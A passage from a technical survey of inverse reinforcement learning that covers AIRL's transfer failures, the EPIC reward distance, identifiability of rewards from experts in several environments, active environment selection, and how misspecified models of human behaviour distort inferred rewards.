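Gleave and Habryka then tried to do the same with AIRL. Their method, meta-AIRL, searches for a starting point for the reward network from which AIRL can learn any one of the tasks in a few steps. They tested it on a car in a valley with a flag on each hill. The car earned 100 points for reaching the correct flag and lost 100 for touching the other. When the correct flag was always on the same side, both AIRL and meta-AIRL found near-optimal solutions.

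In the other version, the correct flag was always the blue one (or, in a second task, always the red one), but the flags' positions varied between episodes. AIRL couldn't reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations, and meta-AIRL also failed. An agent that has learned "go left" does well in the first version, but this one requires something like "go to the blue flag", because the goal is no longer tied to a place. The state included both flags' positions, so the agent had the information it needed.

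Gleave and Habryka suspect the cause is mode collapse, a known weakness of GANs in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of example in the data. Here the learner might settle on one hill and ignore the demonstrations that go to the other. They did not test this explanation, and the evidence comes from one simple environment.

They also report that training a new policy on AIRL's reward failed from most random starting points, even when the policy that AIRL had trained alongside the reward performed well. They conclude that the reward often overfits to that policy.

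### Comparing rewards without training a policy

The score of a new policy trained on a learned reward depends on the training as well as the reward, and a good score can hide a mistake in the reward. An agent that should prefer A to B and B to C, but has learned to prefer A to C and C to B, behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares a learned reward directly with the true one.

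The first step is to remove any shaping, by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S, S′ and A are two states and an action drawn independently at random. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term and subtracts the same amount from the expected value of the bracket, so C(R) stays the same. The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the rewards are equivalent on that sample and 1 when they are exactly opposed. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

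The distance between two rewards depends heavily on which transitions we sample. In the earlier two-state world, two rewards explained the same expert, and the second contained a large amount of shaping, stored by action. If we sample all the moves of that world equally, the two adjusted rewards are identical and their distance is 0. If we sample the moves of the world in which "stay" and "switch" have swapped effects, the first adjusted reward for choosing "stay" in state 0 is −0.69 and the second is 8.31. The two also have opposite signs for every other move, and their distance is 1.

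Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much true value an agent can lose by optimising the learned one, even under new dynamics. The bound requires the transitions sampled to compute the distance to cover every transition that the best policies for the two rewards would make. They recommend a broad sample, and illustrate the reason with a reward that is correct everywhere except at one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. The distance is close to 0 on transitions from an expert, who never goes near that spot, but rises to 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour.

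They then measured rewards learned in the maze that Fu and colleagues used to test AIRL. The table shows distances for the mixed sample and the average true return of new policies over nine runs, where higher returns are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from true reward values | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
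| Learned from comparisons between paths | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's rewards were far from the true reward, and new policies trained on them failed even in the original maze. Yet the policies AIRL trained alongside these rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions those final policies made, but not for the different transitions an untrained policy makes. Gleave and Habryka saw the same pattern in 2018, and it fits the forgetting problem that Fu and colleagues described.

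This conflicts with the 2017 result, in which a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored −8.8 after the wall moved. AIRL has therefore produced both useful and useless rewards on the same maze, which suggests that implementation details matter a lot. The comparison with the other two methods is also uneven, because they learned from direct information about the true reward, while AIRL had only demonstrations.

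The true reward is rarely known outside benchmarks, so researchers usually cannot measure how far a learned reward is from it. Gleave and colleagues propose comparing several learned rewards instead. They argue that independent methods are more likely to agree on a correct answer. Researchers could then inspect one reward from a group of similar ones and draw some conclusions about the rest. But methods that share a mistaken assumption could also agree on a wrong reward.

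According to *STARC* (2023), EPIC maps rewards to a single representative if they differ only by shaping, rescales the representatives, and measures the distance between them. Later distances keep this basic design. DARD, which the paper also covers, changes the mapping but still compares the results by correlation.

### Retraining in the same environment

One of the newest IRL methods does not train a learner alongside the reward, so there is no learner policy for the reward to overfit to, as AIRL's rewards seem to do. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a diffusion policy, a model that generates an action by refining random noise in small steps. The model learns how to change a noisy action to make it more typical of the expert. If the expert is soft-optimal, the action's soft value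 Q rises fastest in the direction of that change, so the method can learn from recordings alone how Q varies between actions in the same state.

It cannot learn the overall value of each state, which is the unknown function v in Cao and colleagues' formula. Chen and colleagues instead choose the values that keep the resulting rewards small, and they set the value of terminal states to zero. They then calculate the reward from the values of successive states.

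The preference for small rewards is a convention and may not select the true reward. In the two-state world, the state-only reward that explains the expert requires the soft value of state 1 to be 1.54 higher than that of state 0. If the data contain all four moves equally often, minimising the average squared reward makes this difference only 0.69.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three mazes, a simulated kitchen and two manipulation tasks. It usually trained two to three times faster than the fastest rival. Averaged over the six tasks, the correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for AIRL. Unlike EPIC, this measure does not remove shaping first, so harmless shaping can lower a reward's score. Policies trained on the new method's reward succeeded 98% of the time in the smallest maze, but only 39% and 31% in the two larger ones.

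In the mazes and the kitchen, the researchers trained a new policy on the learned reward and scored it in the original environment. In the two manipulation tasks, they checked whether the reward distinguished good recordings from bad ones. None of these tests changed the environment. An optimal agent in the original environment would behave the same way whichever values the method chose for the non-terminal states, so retraining there cannot show whether those values were right.

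## Does watching the expert in several environments settle the reward?

Some changes to the reward would not alter an expert's behaviour in a given environment, so we can't detect them by watching the expert there. In a second environment, a different set of changes is undetectable, and only the changes in both sets remain in doubt. This approach assumes that the expert has the same reward in every environment and has learned how each one works. It doesn't require the reward to depend only on the state, or the reward of some action to be known in advance.

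In the earlier two-state world, where the expert can stay or switch, the rewards that fit its behaviour form a line if we ignore constants. Each point on the line corresponds to a different assumption about how much more valuable state 1 is than state 0. For example, v = (0, 0) and v = (0, 10) give two different points.

These two rewards lead to opposite choices in the swapped world, where "stay" moves the agent and "switch" leaves it in place, so we could tell them apart by also watching the expert there. The expert's behaviour there also fits a line of possible rewards, but this line runs in a different direction, and the two lines cross only at the true reward.

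### Environments made to order

Amin and Singh studied this idea in 2016 for an expert who always acts optimally and has a state-only reward. They first assumed that the experimenter can set the dynamics freely. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and let the expert choose between staying in its current state and moving to the other one in the pair. Its choices show which state of each pair it prefers. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
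2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the expert gambles, raise α for that state in the next environment, and if it stays, lower α.

The value of α at which the expert is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Each environment tests all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about 20 environments are enough. The reward's overall scale and additive constant remain unknown, but neither affects how an optimal agent behaves.

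Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also tested a version in which they could only add walls to a 10 by 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Their algorithm tracked the rewards that were still possible and chose each new maze to rule out as many as it could in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of many combinations of maze and settings.

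### Two environments and a noisy expert

A soft-optimal expert reveals more in each environment, because its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can then be enough. Let v and w be the expert's soft values in the first and second environments. Their formula for the rewards that fit a policy applies in both, so

r(s, a) = β log π₁(a | s) + v(s) − γ₁E₁[v(s′)]

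r(s, a) = β log π₂(a | s) + w(s) − γ₂E₂[w(s′)].

The left sides are equal, so subtracting one equation from the other eliminates the reward:

v(s) − γ₁E₁[v(s′)] − w(s) + γ₂E₂[w(s′)] = β log(π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)).

We can observe everything on the right. With n states and k actions, this gives n × k equations for the 2n unknown values. These equations can't determine all 2n values, because adding a constant to the reward shifts both sets of values without changing behaviour. If this shift is all that the equations leave undetermined, we know the values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

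*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Paul Rolland and colleagues, turns this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments, and then it stacks the results for all the actions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The two-state world and its swapped version pass, with rank 3. All 100 pairs of randomly generated environments tested in the paper, with 18 states and 5 actions, also passed.

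The two environments can have the same dynamics if the experts discount the future differently. The test for whether their behaviour reveals the reward then becomes the condition under which one expert would reveal a state-only reward. Adding a second, less patient expert therefore helps in exactly the same environments as assuming a state-only reward, but it allows the reward to depend on the action.

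Rolland and colleagues show that we cannot learn experts' preferences about something like the weather in the earlier example, however many experts we watch, because none of them can influence it. This holds even if each expert lives in a different climate.

The reward may still be good enough for a particular new environment. By their second test, it is good enough exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow the possible rewards any further. They tried this on a grid where the state includes the direction of a randomly changing wind. No number of experts could identify the reward, but four experts, each with a different mix of winds, were enough to train an optimal agent for any other mix. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, because the firm cannot control shocks to its productivity. The reward learned from two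 such firms still predicted the behaviour of a third whose shocks were far more variable.

### A wrong reward that fits both experts

The rank test assumes we know the experts' action probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues warned that statistical errors could make the answer unstable if the equations are nearly redundant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how severe this problem can be.

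The example has two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with a probability of 75%, whatever the current state or action. In the second, that probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The two environments together pass the rank test for any β above zero.

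Now suppose the algorithm returns the true reward with its sign reversed, so state 1 has a reward of −1. The table compares the two rewards when β is one percentage point. In the third environment, the agent can stay in state 0 or leave it, but it can never leave state 1.

| Environment | Choice | True reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Either action | 50% | 50% |
| Second | The action that makes state 0 more likely | 49.8% | 50.2% |
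| Third | Leave state 0 | 79% | 4% |

In the first environment, the negated reward fits perfectly. In the second, the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the negated reward by only about 0.0001. We would have to watch roughly 200,000 choices in state 0 before the expert's 49.8% stood out from pure chance. Yet in the third environment, an agent with the negated reward loses about 4.81 of the 16.2 that it could have earned under the true reward. (Both figures include the entropy bonus. The paper's printed description of the third environment has the agent returning from state 1 instead, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The figure of 4.81 matches the version described here, so the printed one is probably a misprint.)

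The expert's choices have almost no effect in either of the first two environments. One usually leads to state 0 and the other to state 1 whatever the expert does, but this difference doesn't matter for IRL, which depends on the effect of the expert's choices.

### Measuring the difference between two environments

The example passes the rank test because the test checks only whether the two lines of possible rewards cross. They do, but they are nearly parallel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore propose measuring the angle between them.

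With more than two states, the invisible changes form a higher-dimensional space instead of a line, and two such spaces have several principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those used for the earlier angles. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant is invisible in both environments. The second is above zero exactly when the two environments pass the rank test.

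For the two-state world and its swapped version, the second angle is 84 degrees, close to the maximum of 90. If we instead keep the dynamics and watch a second expert with a discount factor of 0.5, the angle is 15 degrees. In the counterexample, it is about 0.4 degrees.

Their first theorem covers two experts. Suppose that under the learned reward, each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of the best possible. In any new environment, the policy trained on that reward then loses at most

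ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

by the true reward. Here θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem.

The formula follows from the picture of crossing lines. With imperfect data, each expert confines the reward to a narrow band around a line. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small patch around the true reward, but nearly parallel bands overlap in a long sliver, and the learned reward can be anywhere along it. With the same constants, the bound for an angle of 0.4 degrees is over 40,000 times weaker than the bound for 84 degrees.

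The constants themselves are discouraging. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factors

k^(2 + H) × exp(2RH/β),

where k is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, β is again the temperature, and H = 1/(1 − γ). For two actions, a largest reward of 1, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, these factors alone come to about 2 trillion. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, we would have to fit the experts more closely than any realistic amount of data allows. The bound gets worse as the temperature falls, because an expert who almost never takes a bad action gives us little evidence of how bad it is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that their conditions are sufficient in the worst case, and they leave open how far the constants can be improved.

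Their second theorem covers a single expert. Its bound on the loss is

ε = (2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards we consider possible. More data reduces ε̂ but has no effect on the second term. A reward learned in one environment is therefore guaranteed to work only in environments similar to it, and the more extreme the rewards we allow, the more similar they have to be.

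Suppose the expert's true reward in the two-state world is the first one, for v = (0, 0), and each action now has the opposite effect 10% of the time. This change turns the line of possible rewards by only 6 degrees. An agent with the true reward still switches out of state 0 80% of the time, and an agent with the reward for v = (0, 1) does so 77% of the time. But an agent with the reward for v = (0, 10) switches only 40% of the time, even though this reward fitted the original behaviour just as well.

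### Two experts in the wind

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm, which amounts to maximum-causal-entropy IRL in several environments at once. Each reward update adds up the differences between expert and policy behaviour from all the environments.

The researchers tested it on a grid where the wind sometimes pushes the agent one square further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. They varied the probability of a push from 1% to 100% and the number of demonstrations per expert from 1,000 to a million. They then trained new policies on the learned reward in a grid with a south wind, and in a windless grid where each action's effect was reassigned to a different action.

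Stronger winds made the two training environments more different, and the second principal angle grew. As the theorem predicts, the learned rewards were then closer to the true one, and the new policies lost less value in both test environments. This supports using the angle to judge which pairs of environments are informative. The experiment doesn't test the size of the bound, and even the smallest of these datasets is large for a task this simple.

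### Choosing where to watch next

When demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to change, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. A robotics lab can alter an object's weight or friction, for example, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In 2024, Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis proposed environment design for IRL, which searches for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than randomly chosen environments did, but came with no guarantee.

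Active IRL chooses from a fixed list of environments. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal at a known temperature. For each environment, it calculates how sharply the expert's behaviour would change if the weights changed in a given direction. This is the information that the environment provides about that direction. An environment provides no information about a shaping change that leaves the expert's behaviour there unchanged.

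The algorithm adds up the information from all the demonstrations so far. The information gain of an environment P is then

g(P) = the largest value, over all directions, of (information from P) / (information so far).

Suppose the reward has two weights, and we have collected 100 units of information about the first and 1 about the second. One environment would add 10 units about the first weight and none about the second, so its gain is 10/100 = 0.1. Another would add 1 unit about the first and 0.5 about the second, for a gain of 0.5/1 = 0.5. We would choose the second environment under this rule, although it provides much less information in total.

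Villin and colleagues prove that once the estimate is reasonably accurate, the value lost in each environment is at most the gain g(P) times a factor shared by all environments. The current reward therefore has the weakest guarantee in the environment with the highest gain. The gain depends on the true reward, which is unknown, so the algorithm uses its current estimate instead. It therefore starts with a warm-up, observing the expert in each environment in turn, before it follows the rule.

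After the warm-up, the upper bound on the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments reveal, not on the number of environments. Many near-duplicate environments therefore do little harm beyond lengthening the warm-up. They do more harm when the environments are taken in turn, because that method keeps returning to them.

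For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term, a bias proportional to the information that the new environment provides about directions that no environment on the list reveals. Reducing this bias requires a better list, not more demonstrations or a cleverer choice from the same list. With a single training environment, the bias plays the same role as the term D² sin²θ_max in the earlier theorem.

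### How much does choosing help?

Villin and colleagues tested active IRL on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, every pair of environments was about equally different. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments were similar and others were unlike all the rest. The table gives the largest loss across 1,000 environments not used for training, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

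| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active IRL, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active IRL, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from several environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

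In the arbitrarily diverse sets, choosing the environments by information gain cut the loss by about a third compared with taking them in turn. In the uniformly diverse sets, the order hardly mattered, as expected when all the environments are about equally informative. Having several environments helped most there, reducing the loss from 18.18 to about 3.

The version without a warm-up scores best, but the guarantee does not cover it. The warm-up length that the theory requires can't be calculated because it depends on the unknown reward, so the researchers used a third of the demonstrations. They conclude that this was longer than necessary.

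Another experiment used 100 random mazes with 49 squares, in which the expert is rewarded for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. Without a warm-up, active IRL did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Its selection rule often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. A demonstration can therefore be useful even when the expert cannot reach a goal.

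### Why did copying beat IRL from one environment?

With only one training environment, IRL did worse than a copied policy in both kinds of set, although transfer to new dynamics is supposed to be its main advantage. Villin and colleagues attribute this to bias from the directions that a single environment does not reveal. That explains why the learned reward transfers poorly, but not why it transfers worse than a policy that does not adjust to the new dynamics.

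One possible reason is that copying works well for some experts. Suppose we watch the expert only in the original two-state world and choose the smallest reward that fits (the one with the lowest sum of squares). After the swap, an agent with this reward chooses "stay" 46% of the time in state 0, while the copied policy does so 20% of the time. If the expert wants to be in state 1, the correct figure is 80%, so IRL comes closer. If the expert doesn't care about the states and just prefers certain actions, the correct figure is 20%, so the copy is perfect. The features in the experiments allowed rewards to depend on the action, so some of the experts' behaviour may have come from preferences for certain actions.

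Noise could also contribute. A single environment may give little information about some reward weights, so that 100 demonstrations estimate them poorly. Such errors barely affect behaviour in the training environment, but planning in a new one can magnify their effect. A copied policy avoids this because it does no planning. The score also counts only the worst of 1,000 environments, which penalises a method whose results vary widely between environments. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

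GAIL's score is less surprising, because GAIL leaves no useful reward once the learner matches the expert. The comparison did not include AIRL.

All these tests used small tables of states, with at most 49 states in Villin and colleagues' problems and 400 in Rolland and colleagues'. The methods need exact or well-estimated dynamics for every environment, and they must solve a separate planning problem in each one whenever the reward changes. Villin and colleagues suggest learning the features with a neural network and measuring information only for the weights of its last layer, but they have not tested this.

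The experts were also programs that replanned perfectly for each new environment. A person in an unfamiliar environment may keep old habits for a while, and an algorithm that assumes full adaptation would treat those habits as preferences.

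## What if the expert does not act as the methods assume?

Maximum-entropy IRL and AIRL both assume that the expert follows the soft-optimal policy for its reward. People depart from this policy in systematic ways. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, steeply over the near future and more gently after that. If an algorithm does not model these departures, the reward it infers will represent some of them as preferences.

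One remedy would be to learn both how a person plans and what they want, but the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair fits if the planner, given the reward, produces the policy we observe. Every possible reward belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed policy.

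Scientists usually reject such contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always outputs the observed policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
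- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each absurd pair needs only that program and a few extra lines. A realistic pair has to specify much more, such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on the price for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic pair's program longer, but they offer this only as a conjecture.

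Simplicity also can't distinguish the realistic pair from its exact opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse. Describing the opposite pair takes only two extra minus signs, because changing the sign of both the reward and the temperature in the soft Bellman equations leaves the policy unchanged. In the earlier two-state world, 80% of the expert's actions lead to state 1. The expert might want to be there and usually succeed, or want to avoid it and usually fail. Maximum-entropy IRL rules out the second explanation by assuming that the temperature is positive.

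Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the opposite pair predicts the same behaviour in all of them. The earlier result that two environments can identify a reward depended on knowing how the expert plans.

### What could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

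The modest assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want lets us reject the pair that reverses everything. We still can't reject a reward for doing whatever the person does, which is close to what AIRL learns when nothing restricts its function f. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state often excludes that reward, but it also excludes genuine preferences about actions.

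Other data can help too. Suppose we pay someone to reach state 1 and they go there. Since we know the reward, we can learn from their behaviour how they plan, and use this to interpret what they do elsewhere, provided they plan in the same way there. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how people plan. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the benefit over assuming noisy rationality was very limited. Shah's team blamed this on the neural network they used for planning.

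Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help distinguish between the explanations. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which parts of the program represent the cards, and this is much harder with a brain.

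The impossibility result therefore rules out learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not standard IRL, which assumes far more about the planner. That assumption is false, so we need to know how much error this causes in the learned preferences.

### Harmless and harmful errors

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an algorithm that assumes the wrong behavioural model still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. If the algorithm assumes the soft-optimal model, the only harmless error is a wrong temperature, which just rescales the reward. The expert's temperature can depend on the reward, as it would if they took more care when more was at stake, but it must be the same in every state.

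Other errors can reverse a preference. In the earlier example of three routes, suppose routes 1 and 2 are each better than route 3 by 0.1. A driver who follows the step-by-step rule takes the road shared by routes 1 and 2 only 52.5% of the time. A soft-optimal driver would give that road a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, for leading to two good routes. An algorithm that assumes soft-optimality therefore subtracts 0.69 from the driver's slight preference of 0.1 for the shared road, and estimates that route 3 is better than the others by 0.59.

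The step-by-step model tolerates more error. If an algorithm assumes this model, the reward it infers has the right optimal policy as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A model of perfect optimality tolerates no error. These results assume that the algorithm knows the person's policy exactly.

No standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that even the smallest error in either can leave the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 is typical of unrelated rewards. In 2022, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give at least a nearly correct ranking.

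For example, suppose someone can go straight home for a reward of 1, or visit a friend first. Walking to the friend has a reward of 0, and walking home from there has a reward of 2. The person's discount factor is 0.91, so the visit is worth 1.82, and at a temperature of 1 they choose it 69% of the time. An algorithm that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could infer either of the last two rewards in this table.

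| | To the friend | Friend to home | Straight home | Chance of a visit at 0.9 | Chance of a visit at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| Inferred, no shaping | 0 | 2.02 | 1 | 69% | 70% |
| Inferred, with shaping | 90 | −97.98 | 1 | 69% | 46% |

Both inferred rewards fit the person's behaviour exactly at a discount factor of 0.9. The second includes a large shaping term, which cancels at 0.9 but lowers the value of the visit by 1 at 0.91.

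A small error in the discount factor can mislead us only if the rewards are very large, but a big error can do so even with ordinary rewards and no shaping. Suppose a café one step away is worth 1 to someone and a restaurant three steps away is worth 2. The person is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, and picks the café 56% of the time. If we know the café's value but assume a discount factor of 0.9, we infer that the restaurant is worth only 0.89, mistaking the person's impatience for a preference for the café.

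For the dynamics, Skalse and Abate use the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If we treat the other directions in the same way, the two rewards produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

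AIRL avoids part of this problem because it needs no model of the dynamics, but it does not correct for an expert's false beliefs about how the environment works.

Skalse and Abate stress that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad pairs. In the two-state world, for example, a wrong discount factor only rescales a state-only reward. But the café and the restaurant also have state-only rewards, so restricting rewards to states doesn't always help. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for people who discount hyperbolically.

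### How fast does the reward error grow?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It measures error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and error in the reward by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, a model can be as close as we like to the person's true behaviour and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. Suppose the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. We see someone choose 1 and infer that θ is near 1. But θ could be near 0 if people with a low θ overvalue a region around 1, which can be so small that it barely affects the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues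 consider this unlikely in practice, because the overvalued region has to be exactly where the data are.

The positive result assumes that the data could identify the reward if we had the right model. It also assumes that the log-probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence in the states the person visits.

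With unlimited data, the reason is simple. At the true reward, the model's log-loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the KL divergence. Moving a distance d away from the best-fitting reward raises the loss by at least cd²/2. The true reward therefore can't be further from the best fit than d² = 2 × KL / c. (The paper's own proof is meant to cover finite data, but it drops a term that may have the wrong sign.)

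The size of c matters a good deal. In the two-state world with a state-only reward, c is about 0.13 near the true reward for an expert who chooses the better action 80% of the time, but only 0.008 for one who does so 99% of the time. The assumption can also fail completely, as in Hong and colleagues' example of a 3 by 3 grid where going up is best for low and high values of the reward parameter but not for those in between.

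In simulations on three small grids, the algorithm had to infer the value of a goal from the behaviour of a biased expert. Some experts underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others had a discount factor below the correct 0.98. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the algorithm had to infer the position of the landing pad from experts who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning. In every case, the error in the reward grew steadily with the KL divergence, without sudden jumps.

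They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the algorithm's human model from a near-optimal player to this imitation, the error in the inferred position fell.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The final model was the same policy that stood in for the players, so the error was almost bound to shrink, and the unknown reward was only a single number. A real improvement to a model of human behaviour might fix one bias and leave others, and the experiment doesn't show whether the inferred reward would still improve steadily in that case.

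### Irrational behaviour can be more informative

Chan and colleagues simulated a wider range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. They used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and 64 possible rewards. For each bias, they calculated how much probability an ideal observer would give to the true reward after watching up to 30 steps.

When the observer knew the exact bias, it could often infer preferences more easily from biased experts than from a perfectly rational one. With 30 steps of data, every type of bias except loss aversion improved inference at its best setting. This happens because a rational agent often behaves the same way under different preferences. In a driving simulator, a rational driver merged between two cars whether or not they cared much about speed, while a short-sighted driver who cared about speed tried to overtake by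 going off the road.

The table shows the driving results. The observer chose among four possible rewards, so guessing uniformly gives a log-loss of log 4, or 1.386. The similarity column, from a second inference method, compares the true and inferred reward weights, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log-loss | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
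| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about the reward, while the one who planned three steps ahead gave about as much information as ruling out two of the four rewards.

This advantage depends on knowing the bias. An observer who wrongly assumed noisy rationality could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 rewards as equally likely. This is possible because log-loss penalises confident mistakes. Giving the true reward a probability of 1% produces a loss of 4.6, compared with 4.2 for treating all the rewards as equally likely. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality.

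Chan and colleagues show that the standard model can be badly wrong about a strongly biased person. Hong and colleagues show that, in their tasks, the error shrinks smoothly as the model gets closer to the truth. These results answer different questions, so they don't conflict, and both are reasons to build better models of people.

### Why transfer theory is less pessimistic

Recent work on transfer between environments treats an imperfect expert as a manageable problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that all their guarantees still apply when the expert is suboptimal, with an extra error term. Villin and colleagues state that the extra error in theirs is proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's finding that even the smallest error can be disastrous.

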